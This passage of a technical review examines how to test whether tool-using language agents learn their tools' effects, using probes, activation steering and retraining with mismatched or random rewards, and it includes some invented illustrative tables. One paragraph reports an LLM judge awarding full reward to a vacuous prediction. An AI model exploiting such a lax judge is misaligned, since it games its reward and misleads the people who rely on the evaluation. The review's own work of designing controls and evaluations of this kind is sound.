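The paper gives a different reason on each cube for leaving out the lowest group. On the small cube, these models solved almost nothing, so reinforcement learning had hardly any successes to reward. On the standard cube, they started so low that they had more room to improve. But these reasons are nearly opposites, and the exclusion more than doubles the correlation on the standard cube, where the difference in gain is small either way. More state training also raised both quantities, so they would correlate even if the training helped for some reason other than better knowledge of the cube.

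The result suggests that probe accuracy may help a developer who has several checkpoints, but can run reinforcement learning on only one, choose which to train. The result doesn't show whether reinforcement learning on tool feedback gives an agent better information about the state. To find out, the evaluator has to probe the same model before and after the training.

### Probes that answer a different question

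Most probes of tool-using agents are trained to predict something other than a tool's effects. Yeats and colleagues tested whether a probe could tell correct tool calls from incorrect ones, using 18 models and 750 function-calling tasks per model. The errors included invented parameters, missing arguments, and arguments of the right type with the wrong value. Among the models with over 80 per cent accuracy, AUROC was above 0.80 for most models at most layers, and about 0.06 higher for 70-billion-parameter models than for those with around 8 billion. Probes trained on some kinds of error often detected others, with an AUROC above 0.75 for many models. The samples of errors were small, because each of these models made fewer than 150 errors and only 30 per cent of the tasks were used for testing.

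Sun and colleagues tested whether a model's activations indicate that a task requires a tool. They had each model answer without tools and labelled a task "tool needed" if the model failed. A probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. The models still called tools far too often; Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

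A third group of probes predicts failure. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), Ruan, Huang and colleagues trained probes to predict whether an agent would eventually fail in a crafting game or an online shop, with a separate probe for each of the first six rounds of interaction. They compared the probes with a classifier that used only behaviour, such as the number of tokens and error messages so far. In the first round, the classifier was barely better than chance, while the probe already did as well as the classifier at its best. Stopping runs that were predicted to fail cut the generated text by up to 60 per cent, with a target of keeping 90 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded.

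All three kinds of probe may be useful for running agents efficiently and safely, but none of them tests whether the agent understands a tool's effects. When the user asks to move the budget review to 3 pm, a `move_event` call with the right arguments is correct, needed and successful whether or not the move also loses the review's room booking.

### When a probe reads difficulty or length

A probe can also score well by detecting something simpler than what it is meant to detect, such as the difficulty of the task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks. An agent ran each task ten times, succeeding nine times on one and once on the other. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Of the 100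 pairs of a failed and a successful run, it ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, and ties count as half. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because every run gets the same score.

For larger collections of tasks, the pooled AUROC splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{pooled}}=v\,A_{\text{within}}+(1-v)\,A_{\text{across}}$$

Here v is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same model attempting the same task. It was below 0.07 per cent in the study's collections, so the pooled score comes almost entirely from comparing runs across different tasks or models. On 80,036 runs of a programming agent, the predictor given only failure rates had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and a within-task AUROC of 0.500.

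Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then probed the activations of two open models that had attempted 500 programming tasks ten times each. They read the activations at the last token after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns, at four layers. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other, where chance is 0.5. Probes recovered other information much better, explaining up to 98 per cent of the variance in run length and identifying which code repository the task came from. For the first model, a baseline using only three measures of length had a higher pooled AUROC than the best activation probe at all four turns, by 0.03 to 0.09, but its within-task AUROC was about 0.50.

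These results make it less clear what the early warnings that Ruan and colleagues found mean, but they don't refute them. Ruan's team kept all attempts at a task on the same side of each split, which stops a probe from memorising tasks but not from learning that long recipes usually fail. However, Ruan's agents were much smaller, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that weaker agents' failures are easier to predict. Ruan's team ran each task four or eight times, so the within-task score could be calculated from the same runs.

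The tool-need probe has a similar weakness, because hard tasks often have obvious signs of difficulty, such as trillion-scale arithmetic or made-up historical events. Sun and colleagues tested this with a second probe trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. They used each probe to control one model's tool use. At one comparable setting, the model reached 84.8 per cent accuracy with the original probe and 82.2 per cent with the difficulty probe, which also led to slightly more tool calls. The labels based on the model's own failures therefore helped, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the original probe may still depend partly on surface signs of difficulty.

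### Controls for a probe of tool effects

A probe for the released room could go wrong in the same ways. If large meetings have longer attendee lists and nearly always have rooms, the probe could predict the label from the length of the history. Several controls take little enough effort to include every time.

The train/test split should keep all transitions from one task, and preferably one task template, on the same side. Emami and colleagues split their data at random, so the training and test sets may contain different actions added to the same plan. The evaluator should also report AUROC for pairs from the same task, which requires a pool with suitable pairs, such as two calls from the same point in a run, only one of which releases a room.

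Two baselines measure how well a classifier can do without the model's activations. One uses only lengths, such as the number of tokens and turns, and the other uses only the words of the history and the call. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) shows how much the second baseline can matter. It probes IRIS and DIAMOND, two simulators that learn to predict the next image of an Atari game. Neither is a language agent, so the equivalent of the text baseline uses raw pixels. The score is R², where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and negative values are worse than that.

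| Linear probe on Breakout, R² | Ball, horizontal position | Paddle position |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS activations | 0.85 | 0.9994 |
| DIAMOND activations | 0.81 | 1.0000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | 0.9989 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.14 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.53 |

The ball's position is better evidence than the paddle's that the simulators represent the game. The pixel baseline shows that a linear probe can read the paddle's position straight from the image, whereas the probe can find the ball only after the simulator has processed the image.

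Shuffling the labels, as in the last row, checks for leaks between training and test data. A probe trained on shuffled labels should be no better than chance, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues confirmed that theirs was not. They also gave the probe a feature that contained the answer, and the probe scored 1.000, so a fault in the method can't explain their near-chance results.

A random-label control task measures how much a probe can memorise. The evaluator flips a coin once for each meeting room in the pool and labels every transition with the result for its room. If a probe predicts these labels on new transitions with an AUROC of 0.85, it can identify rooms and memorise a label for each. An AUROC of 0.90 on the real label would then be unimpressive. Shuffling can't detect this memorisation, because it gives the same room different labels in different transitions.

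The most important control for this evaluation is a probe of the same design, fitted separately to the base model's activations on the same transitions. Emami and colleagues don't report this control, so their near-perfect validity scores don't show how much the fine-tuning contributed. Gemma may have been able to tell valid actions from invalid ones before fine-tuning.

### When the probe itself learns what the tool does

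A probe fitted to labelled `move_event` calls can predict room releases well even if the model hasn't learned that `move_event` affects rooms. The history shows whether each event has a room, so any competent model's activations will probably contain that fact. The probe can then learn from the labels that moving an event with a room releases the room, and the other controls don't rule this out.

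To avoid this, the evaluator can fit the probe on other tools, whose effects are fully described in the prompt. For example, the prompt might state that `cancel_event` releases the room and `rename_event` doesn't. The probe then learns how the model represents a release that the model has read about. Next, the evaluator applies the probe to tools whose descriptions don't mention rooms, using only events that have a room booked. The positive cases are `move_event` calls, and the negative cases are calls to tools that leave the room booking unchanged.

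These invented AUROC scores show what the two methods might give:

| Probe fitted on | Tested on | Base model | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| `move_event` calls with known results | Other `move_event` calls | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Documented tools | Undocumented tools, including `move_event` | 0.56 | 0.84 |

The top row would suggest that training added nothing. The bottom row is good evidence that the trained agent's activations connect `move_event` with a released room, because neither the prompt nor the probe's labels could have supplied that connection. The evaluator needs several undocumented tools of each kind, since otherwise the score may depend on a chance resemblance between two names. A low score for both models is harder to interpret, because a model may represent a release it has read about differently from one it has learned by experience. The evaluator can check for this by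 adding the missing sentence to the description of `move_event` and seeing whether the probe then detects the release.

### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe can find information that doesn't affect what the model does next. Later layers may use different combinations of the numbers in the activation vector, or the probe may combine facts that the model never combines.

Emami and colleagues' results show that the information in a model's activations can differ widely from what its output reflects. Besides fitting probes, they measured how often a model gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one. They trained models on three kinds of plan: random sequences of valid actions, random sequences that never return to an earlier state, and plans from a conventional planning program (the "optimal" plans).

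| Training plans | Validity probe, F1 | All valid actions ranked first, Blocksworld | All valid actions ranked first, Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | About 1.0 | 80% | 82% |
| Random, no repeated states | About 1.0 | 36% | 33% |
| Optimal | About 1.0 | 9% | 4% |

The ranking test is stricter than the probes, since one misplaced action is enough to fail a plan. The figures for optimal plans may also be low because that training rewards the model for writing one particular action, not for giving other valid actions a high probability. Still, a good probe score doesn't guarantee that the information reaches the output. In harder problems with 6 to 10 blocks, the model trained on random plans never reached the goal, although its validity probes worked well.

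Sun and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their tool-need probe, that models "already know" when they need a tool and fail to act on it. They improved the models' decisions by starting each response with a sentence, chosen according to the probe's score, stating either that the model could answer unaided or that it had to call a tool. Across the six models, this cut tool calls by 38 per cent and accuracy by 1.7 points. The improvement shows that the probe's score is useful and that models respond to an explicit hint. It doesn't show that a model would have used the information in its activations without help, because the probe extracted that information and the added sentence gave the model the result.

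### Changing the activation

An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, along which the probe's score rises fastest. The evaluator adds a multiple of this direction to the activation and lets the model carry on from there:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\hat{w}$$

Here h is the original activation, ŵ is the list of probe weights scaled to length 1, and α sets the size and sign of the push. If the model uses this direction to represent the released room, pushing the activation along it should change what the model predicts about the room.

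Zhang tried this on IRIS while it simulated Breakout, but reports no intervention figures for DIAMOND. He shifted the layer 5 activations along the directions for the ball and the paddle, then calculated how much the simulator's predictions changed using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The change grew steadily with the size of the shift, with a correlation of about 0.97. At the largest reported shift, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. Zhang concludes that IRIS uses its representations of the ball and the paddle.

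The evidence for that is weak. A larger push in almost any direction will usually disturb a network's predictions more, so a high correlation is expected even for a meaningless direction. The paper gives no results for random directions of the same length. It also measures only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way. The effects were also small. By comparison, replacing the most important of the 16 pieces into which IRIS divides each image changed the predictions by more than 1.0 on the same measure.

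In a more specific test on the cube models, Gupta and colleagues removed the current cube's colours from the activations at each step and wrote in those of a different cube, equally far from its solution but with no good next move in common. An intervention succeeded if the model then preferred a move that was good for the substituted cube. Random disturbance would rarely produce this, because the new move has to suit a particular arrangement of colours. The models with state training followed the substituted cube more often, on both sizes of cube, which the researchers take to mean that these models rely more on their internal picture of the cube. Part of the difference could also come from the probes, which were more accurate on these models, so the interventions probably wrote in the new colours more precisely.

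### What an intervention on a calendar agent would need

Both kinds of model worked in small worlds where a program can list the whole state. An agent with a calendar has a longer history and more ways to reach a decision, so the evaluator has to choose the situation carefully.

The task should make the agent's next call depend on whether a meeting still has its room. Suppose the user asks for a change to the budget review and says it must still have a room afterwards. The agent calls either `move_event`, which releases Room 4 at 2 pm, or `rename_event`, which doesn't. Both tools return "Event updated". The evaluator uses the probe fitted on documented tools to alter the activation at the last token of the call. The evaluator then asks the agent "Is Room 4 free at 2 pm?" in one copy of the run and observes its next call in another.

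| Call | Change to the activation | Expected answer if the agent uses the information | Expected next call |
|---|---|---|---|
| `move_event` | None | Free | `book_room` |
| `move_event` | Push towards "not released" | "Booked" more often | Ends without booking more often |
| `rename_event` | None | Booked | Ends without booking |
| `rename_event` | Push towards "released" | "Free" more often | An unnecessary `book_room` more often |
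| Either | Random direction, same length | About the same as with no change | About the same as with no change |

As a further control, the evaluator can push along the direction for another effect, such as whether the attendees get an email. This should change the agent's answers about email but not the bookings. After each push, the evaluator should also ask the agent for the review's time and check that its calls are still valid, because too strong a push can make the model fail at everything. The evaluator should choose the layer and strength on one set of tasks and report results from another. Gupta and colleagues chose the strength of their interventions based on how often the interventions succeeded, which is a reasonable way to find a setting that works but can inflate the reported success rate.

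The agent may look up the calendar before its next booking and find out what is actually booked. That is sensible behaviour, so lookups need a separate count. Comparing the model's probability of calling `book_room` before and after the push is more sensitive than counting calls, because a push may make the booking much less likely without changing the agent's most likely action.

If a push changes the agent's answers about the room but not its calls, the agent probably uses the information to answer questions but ignores it, or works from something else, when it acts. If nothing changes, the agent may still know about the room, because a transformer can look back at the whole history when it writes each new token and work out the release again from the original call. Pushing the activations at every token after the call, and at several layers, makes this less likely. Gupta and colleagues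 intervened at several layers when they overwrote the cube's colours in three of the small model's eight.

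## Retraining with wrong feedback to find what caused the gain

Altering an agent's activations can show which information it uses, but not which part of its training supplied that information. To find that out, the evaluator retrains the base model with one part of the feedback, such as the tool's observations, deliberately made wrong. If the agent improves as much with wrong observations as with true ones, better knowledge of what the tools do isn't needed to explain the gain.

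Researchers have so far used this method mainly on agents trained to predict observations. Several groups have found that this training also improves task success, and they attribute the improvement to what the model learned about its environment.

### The case that learning effects improves action

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, train a model to predict the results of actions before rewarding it for completing tasks. The model first attempts the training tasks, and each step becomes an example containing the history, the action and the observation that followed. In training, the model sees the history and the action, reasons in writing, and predicts the observation. An embedding model compares the prediction with the actual observation, and the reward is normally 1 if the two are close enough and 0 otherwise. The update works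 as in outcome-reward training, but uses several predictions per example instead of several attempts per task.

They tested the method in ALFWorld, the simulated household, and in τ²-bench, where agents help customers of shops, airlines and phone companies.

| | Household | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that earn the reward, before → after (%) | 16.8 → 76.2 | 18.9 → 73.8 |
| Predictions that human judges accept, before → after (%) | 11 → 67 | 13 → 61 |
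| Task success, before → after (%) | 13.0 → 32.6 | 31.9 → 38.8 |
| Task success after outcome-reward training, without → with prediction training first (%) | 81.0 → 87.9 | 38.0 → 43.7 |

The first row covers 512 unseen transitions per benchmark. By itself it would be weak evidence, because the model had been trained to satisfy this measure. The human judges, who didn't know which model had made each prediction, confirm that the predictions really improved.

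The customer-service predictions contain less information about the tools' effects. Yu and colleagues replaced the values in structured tool responses with field names and types to stop the model from memorising customers' details. A model trained this way on the calendar would learn that a lookup returns a time and a room, but not which time or room. It would still have to predict short status messages, such as errors.

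*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a prediction stage before fine-tuning on an expert's recorded runs. At each step of a run, the model proposes other actions, the environment executes them, and the model learns to predict the results, including error messages. Compared with fine-tuning on the expert's actions alone, adding this stage raised the scores of all three models on all eight benchmarks, by 0.9 to 18.4 points. In the three environments where training continued with outcome rewards, the models that had learned prediction also ended with higher scores.

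One of their comparisons suggests that part of this gain doesn't depend on observations. They trained a model to prefer the expert's action to its own alternatives, without showing it the results of any of these actions. This added 5.8 points in an online shop, compared with 11.3 from prediction training, and 2.3 points in the household, compared with 5.4. The training soon collapsed, and the figures come from the best copy of the model saved before then, so they may somewhat overstate the gain from this method.

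Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, train acting and predicting together. Outcome-reward training normally treats an observation only as something to read before the next call. Their method also makes the model predict it, using the same runs, by minimising

$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda L_{\text{prediction}},\qquad \lambda = 1-\frac{\text{average reward on the task}}{\text{maximum reward}}$$

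The prediction loss therefore has the most weight on tasks the agent usually fails and none on tasks it always completes. It has no effect on words the model already expects, and only a weak effect on words to which the model gives almost no probability, such as random product codes. With the standard text-prediction loss instead, the agent did worse than with outcome reward alone.

Lu and colleagues also ran controls with wrong observations. These are success rates for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters:

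| Training | Household (%) | Online shop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 70.0 | 60.6 |
| With prediction of true observations | 77.9 | 68.6 |
| With observations shuffled among actions | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| With random text as observations | 69.8 | 60.8 |

Most of the gain disappeared when the observations no longer matched the actions. This is good evidence that learning what actions do can help an agent that also trains on task reward. It fits Gupta, Leslie and colleagues' finding that Rubik's cube models with better state information gained more from later reinforcement learning. According to Che and colleagues, a method called ECHO also trains terminal agents on prediction.

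### Four versions of the same training

Che and colleagues tested whether the gains that Yu's team reported depend on correct observations. They used the same kind of reward and the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 20,000 recorded transitions from the household and 20,000 from ScienceWorld, a simulation of science tasks. They compared four conditions:

- **Base:** the model gets no further training.
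- **True observations:** a prediction earns a reward of 1 if it is close to the observation that actually followed.
- **Mismatched observations:** the rule is the same, but the target is a real observation from a different transition.
- **Coin flip:** the reward is 1 or 0 at random, whatever the model predicted.

Suppose a calendar model predicts the result of a `move_event` call. With true observations, it earns the reward by predicting something close to "Event updated". With mismatched observations, the target might be a list of free rooms from another run. The model can still learn what the calendar's responses usually look like, but not which call leads to which response. If a coin flip decides the reward, the model can't learn even that from the reward. All three trained conditions use the same prompts, number of training steps and other settings.

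The study also includes a variant with no reward, to check that the results don't depend on reinforcement learning. A frozen copy of the base model acts as the teacher, with the next observation in its prompt. The student's prompt leaves out that observation, and the student is trained to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each word of the student's prediction. In the mismatched version, the teacher's prompt contains an observation from a different transition.

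After training, each model attempted every task 64 times. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@64 is the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once. For a task with c successes in n attempts, the general formula is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n include a success. With 4 successes in 64 attempts, pass@1 is 6 per cent and pass@8 is 42 per cent. Pass@64 gives a lot of credit for variety. An agent with only a 2 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a 73 per cent chance of solving the task at least once in 64.

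### Wrong observations, nearly the same success

These are the results in the household when the prompt listed the actions available at each step:

| Training (all figures in %) | Prediction accuracy | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Steps with no executed action | Steps spent in loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 | 63.3 | 24.7 |
| True observations | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 | 19.4 | 3.3 |
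| Mismatched observations | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 | 14.3 | 2.1 |
| Coin flip | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 | 19.5 | 1.9 |
| Teacher with true observations | 59.1 | 29.3 | 73.0 | 37.6 | 5.8 |
| Teacher with mismatched observations | 43.8 | 26.7 | 75.6 | 35.8 | 4.3 |

The earlier comparison of matched models showed that the agents trained on true and mismatched observations differ sharply in prediction accuracy but little in pass@1. Their pass@64 is also almost the same. The percentages fit a set of 274 tasks, which would mean the agents' totals differ by two tasks. Even the coin flip produced 73 per cent of the pass@1 gain seen with true observations.

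Correct observations still helped when the agent had only one attempt per task. The model trained on them scored 2.7 points higher than the one trained on mismatched observations and 6.9 points higher than the coin-flip model. True observations had a similar lead of 2.6 points in the teacher's version. With eight attempts per task, the lead over mismatched observations disappeared. Che and colleagues conclude that correct content mainly helps an agent choose well on a given attempt, while other effects of training increase the range of tasks it can ever solve.

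The prediction scores need the same control. Coin-flip feedback raised accuracy by 7 points, compared with 11 for true observations. Someone comparing only the scores before and after training would have attributed all 11 points to learning about the household, although practice at answering this kind of question probably accounts for much of the rise.

### What improved instead

The untrained agent wasted most of its steps. An episode lasts up to 30 steps, and the untrained agent successfully executed about 11 actions per episode (the average number of steps multiplied by the share that worked). The agents trained with true observations, mismatched observations and coin flips executed 19, 21 and 20 respectively, and spent far less time repeating the same actions. An agent that executes nearly twice as many actions should complete more tasks even if it knows no more about the household.

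Training also changed the agents' reasoning. In a sample of 300 steps per condition, the base model proposed an action and then switched to another in 6 per cent of steps, compared with 12 per cent after training on either true observations or coin flips. A language model labelled these changes of mind, and an independent review of 60 of its positive labels confirmed only 40, so the exact rates are doubtful.

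A further test compared the models at 710 fixed points in household tasks. The model trained on true observations had clearly learned more about the results of actions than the model trained on mismatched ones. It favoured the true next observation over a false one by an extra 9.19 in log-probability, which multiplies the odds by about 10,000. But this knowledge made little difference to what the agent did. When the models reasoned before acting, the trained models' actions resembled each other more than they resembled the base model's.

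An agent can succeed despite a wrong prediction. In one run, an agent trained on mismatched observations had to heat an apple and stood in front of an open microwave, holding the apple. It reasoned that the microwave wouldn't work because there was no apple inside. It considered the stove, then tried the microwave anyway and completed the task.

### When the agent has to write its own commands

The order of the conditions changed when the prompt gave only the general form of each command, such as "take (object) from (receptacle)", and left the agent to fill it in. ScienceWorld always works this way.

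| Training (all figures in %) | Household, pass@1 | Household, pass@64 | Science, prediction accuracy | Science, pass@1 | Science, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.0 | 1.1 | 36.7 | 0.7 | 9.5 |
| True observations | 9.0 | 52.9 | 71.7 | 1.7 | 11.5 |
| Mismatched observations | 14.5 | 70.8 | 10.1 | 1.1 | 14.5 |
| Coin flip | 14.3 | 74.1 | 33.9 | 1.3 | 16.0 |

In the household, the agent trained on true observations now did worst of the three trained agents. Its commands failed more often, so it executed about 10 actions per episode, compared with 14 for mismatched observations and 12 for the coin flip. The reversal may therefore have happened because the agent had trouble writing valid commands, rather than because it made worse choices about what to do. The study doesn't establish why true observations would have this effect.

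The gain in knowledge was clearest on the science tasks. Training on true observations almost doubled prediction accuracy, while training on coin-flip feedback slightly lowered it, so general practice can't explain the rise. Yet the agent trained on true observations solved only four more of the 200 tasks than the base model, while the coin-flip agent solved thirteen more. These results are a poor test of whether knowledge helps a competent agent. Knowing what a command does can't help an agent that can't write it, and all three trained agents failed to execute an action in at least 69 per cent of their steps.

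According to the paper's abstract, mismatched targets lower prediction accuracy by 15.3–61.6%. These figures are percentage points. Accuracy fell by 15.3 points for the teacher's version in the household tasks and by 61.6 points in the science tasks, where the relative fall was 86 per cent.

### Random rewards for a web agent

Che and colleagues trained a vision-language model with coin flips as feedback on VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. Pass@64 rose 5 points, from 34.8 to 39.8 per cent; the 14.3 per cent gain in the abstract is the relative increase. On the site modelled on Reddit, pass@64 stayed at 16.2 per cent. Overall, pass@1 rose by about 1 point. The agent looped less and ended more episodes by itself instead of running into a limit.

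The only comparison here is between the base model and the coin flip. It shows that some improvement is possible without information about the environment, but it doesn't rule out that true observations would have helped more. Knowledge of lasting effects could hardly have affected the results, because the evaluation excluded tasks that change the website.

### Why a coin flip might help

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Che and colleagues cite, also found that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning even when the reward is random or otherwise contains little or no information about the right answer. Such gains are already known in the Qwen family, and Che and colleagues studied only small Qwen models. Their result therefore needs repeating in other model families before anyone treats it as a general fact about agents.

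The mechanism is unclear. Because the coin flips don't depend on what the model wrote, their pushes towards and away from particular answers should cancel out on average. Any one training run could still drift, so a different sequence of flips might have produced a noticeably different agent, and the study doesn't report repeated runs. The training objective also contains a small term that favours varied output, which might encourage a wider search. All the reinforcement-learning conditions include this term, so comparing them can't show its effect.

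Two further conditions give a rough idea of the variation. In both, the usual rewards are calculated from true or mismatched observations and then shuffled among the eight predictions for each example, so a prediction's reward no longer depends on its content.

| Uninformative reward, actions listed (%) | Prediction accuracy | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 |
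| Shuffled, from true observations | 52.0 | 28.4 | 71.5 |
| Shuffled, from mismatched observations | 49.6 | 31.7 | 75.6 |

All three raised pass@1 by 17 to 20 points, so that gain looks solid. Pass@64 varied by 16 points, which makes the coin flip's first place on that measure much less convincing. Shuffling also significantly lowered pass@64 relative to the unshuffled versions (McNemar's test). Rewarding the right prediction evidently helps somewhat even when the target is wrong, perhaps because the model learns to write in the environment's style.

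These results seem to conflict with a control that Yu and colleagues ran on the same model in the same household. When they rewarded predictions only for being well formed, success rose from 13.0 to just 15.1 per cent, so they concluded that neither better formatting nor exposure to the data explained their gains.

The conflict may come from how the reward enters the update. In both studies, the reward changes the model more when a prediction's reward is further above or below its group's average. Once the model writes eight well-formed predictions every time, they all earn 1 and the reward no longer changes the model. Eight coin flips all agree only once in 128 times, so the model trained on coin-flip rewards keeps changing throughout. If this explanation is right, the formatting control trained the model much less, despite using the same data and number of steps, and it couldn't rule out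 the effects that Che's team found.

### Why the starting point matters

Lu and colleagues found that shuffled observations gave almost no benefit, whereas Che's team found that mismatched observations gave almost the full benefit. Much of this difference probably comes from the studies' baselines. Lu's team measured what prediction added to outcome-reward training, which had already produced an agent that completed 70 per cent of household tasks. Che's team measured the gain over an untrained agent that failed to act in most of its steps, so almost any training could help.

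Correct content helped by a similar amount in the two studies. In the household tasks, true observations added 5.7 points more than shuffled ones in Lu's study, and 2.7 to 6.9 points more than the controls in Che's when the prompt listed the actions. The match is only rough because the models and methods differ, but it suggests that knowing what actions do adds a few points per attempt, while the general effects of training add much more for an agent that can barely operate its tools.

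The largest gain in Lu's study could have either explanation. A small Llama model succeeded on 4.0 per cent of shopping tasks when trained with outcome reward alone, and on 62.2 per cent when prediction was added. With outcome reward alone, it succeeded so rarely that it had almost nothing to learn from. True observations may have taught it how the shop works, or any extra training signal may have been enough for it to start succeeding. The controls with wrong observations used the Qwen model, so they don't show which explanation is right for the Llama model.

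### Predicting what a decision needs

Supporters of prediction training can reply that the whole next observation is the wrong thing to predict. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes agent-authored world modelling instead. As Che and colleagues describe it, the method prompts the agent to say what it needs to know before acting, then builds prediction targets from the transitions relevant to its answer. On this view, Che and colleagues' audit shows that much of an observation is irrelevant to the next decision, but not that knowledge of effects is useless.

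Their scoring of predictions gives this reply some support. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged whether each prediction described the action's effect correctly, with instructions to ignore which objects turn up on a shelf or in a drawer. That is fair, since the agent has no way to be certain of this in advance. But Yu and colleagues say that guessing where objects are likely to be is a key challenge in this household, so the accuracy figures may leave out some of the knowledge that would help the agent most. The log-probability test doesn't use the judge, but it has a related weakness because it adds up the log-probabilities of every word in the observation, whether or not the word matters.

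A reward can fail to measure what it should in the same way. When Yu's team used a language model as the judge during training, one prediction said only that the next observation "will describe the contents of countertop 1" or mention anything special about it. The judge gave this prediction full marks, although it was no use for finding a tomato.

However, an agent that chooses its own targets won't ask about a meeting's room if it doesn't suspect that moving the meeting affects the room. The test questions should therefore come from the recorded state changes, whatever targets the agent trained on. Training on targets chosen by the agent also needs its own mismatched control, because asking what matters before acting might improve decisions even if every answer in training were wrong.

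### Using the controls on an agent trained on task reward

All of Che's trained models learned from predictions, so their results don't show what ordinary outcome-reward training teaches an agent about its tools. The same approach can test this, but the controls need some changes. Most of the base model's calls should work before the experiment starts. Otherwise, improvements in formatting will swamp everything else, as they probably did in the household. A short round of fine-tuning on invented tools can provide this, and the resulting model becomes the starting point for every version:

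| Version | Reward | Observations | What the agent can't learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | True | True | – |
| Shuffled reward | True rewards, reassigned among attempts at the same task | True | Which attempts succeeded |
| Swapped reports | True | Reports about rooms come from other runs | What `move_event` does to rooms |

Shuffled rewards are a better control here than coin flips. If all the attempts at a task succeed or all fail, neither the true rewards nor the shuffled ones produce an update. Coin flips would nearly always produce an update, so an agent trained on them would get more training than the ordinary agent.

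The evaluator can swap only the reports about the effect under test. Swapping every observation wouldn't work, because the agent has to read an event's identifier before it can move the event. When the agent looks up Room 4 after moving the budget review, it sees a room status drawn at random from another run, so its observations show no link between moving an event and releasing its room. The success check still uses the real calendar and covers only the event's time, so the reward remains correct.

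Suppose the tool's description doesn't mention rooms, and the results are as follows:

| | Task success (%) | Correct predictions about the room (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40 | 45 |
| Ordinary | 72 | 68 |
| Shuffled reward | 54 | 51 |
| Swapped reports | 71 | 46 |

The shuffled reward produced 14 of the 32 points gained in task success, so nearly half the improvement didn't depend on the agent knowing which attempts had worked. Swapping the reports removed almost all of the gain in predictions about the room, so the ordinary agent learned this effect by running the tools. But the swap lowered task success by only 1 point, so this knowledge contributed little or nothing to the score.

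The ordinary agent may know no more about the room than the agent with swapped reports. Outcome-reward training normally adjusts only the probability of what the agent wrote, so a report about a room can affect the model only through the reasoning and calls that follow it. A check that ignores rooms gives the agent little reason to think about them. Adding Lu's prediction loss to the ordinary version, once with true reports and once with swapped ones, would show whether the agent could have learned the effect from the same runs.

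Both agents should then attempt new tasks in which the review must keep a room, using the real calendar with true reports. If the ordinary agent more often books a room without looking first than the agent trained on swapped reports does, its knowledge is useful even though the training score never showed it.

Consistently false feedback is an even stronger test. If every lookup during training shows that the room stayed with the meeting, an agent that learns from execution should predict that, while one that relies on the tool's name or on general knowledge of calendars should not. The evaluator has to discard an agent that learns this, because it now believes something false about a real tool.

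Training three versions three times each requires nine runs, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. If the evaluator can run only one control, the swapped reports are the best choice for testing a claim about effects, because they change what the agent can learn about the room without changing the reward. The shuffled reward is better for testing a claim that the agent improved by learning from its successes and failures.
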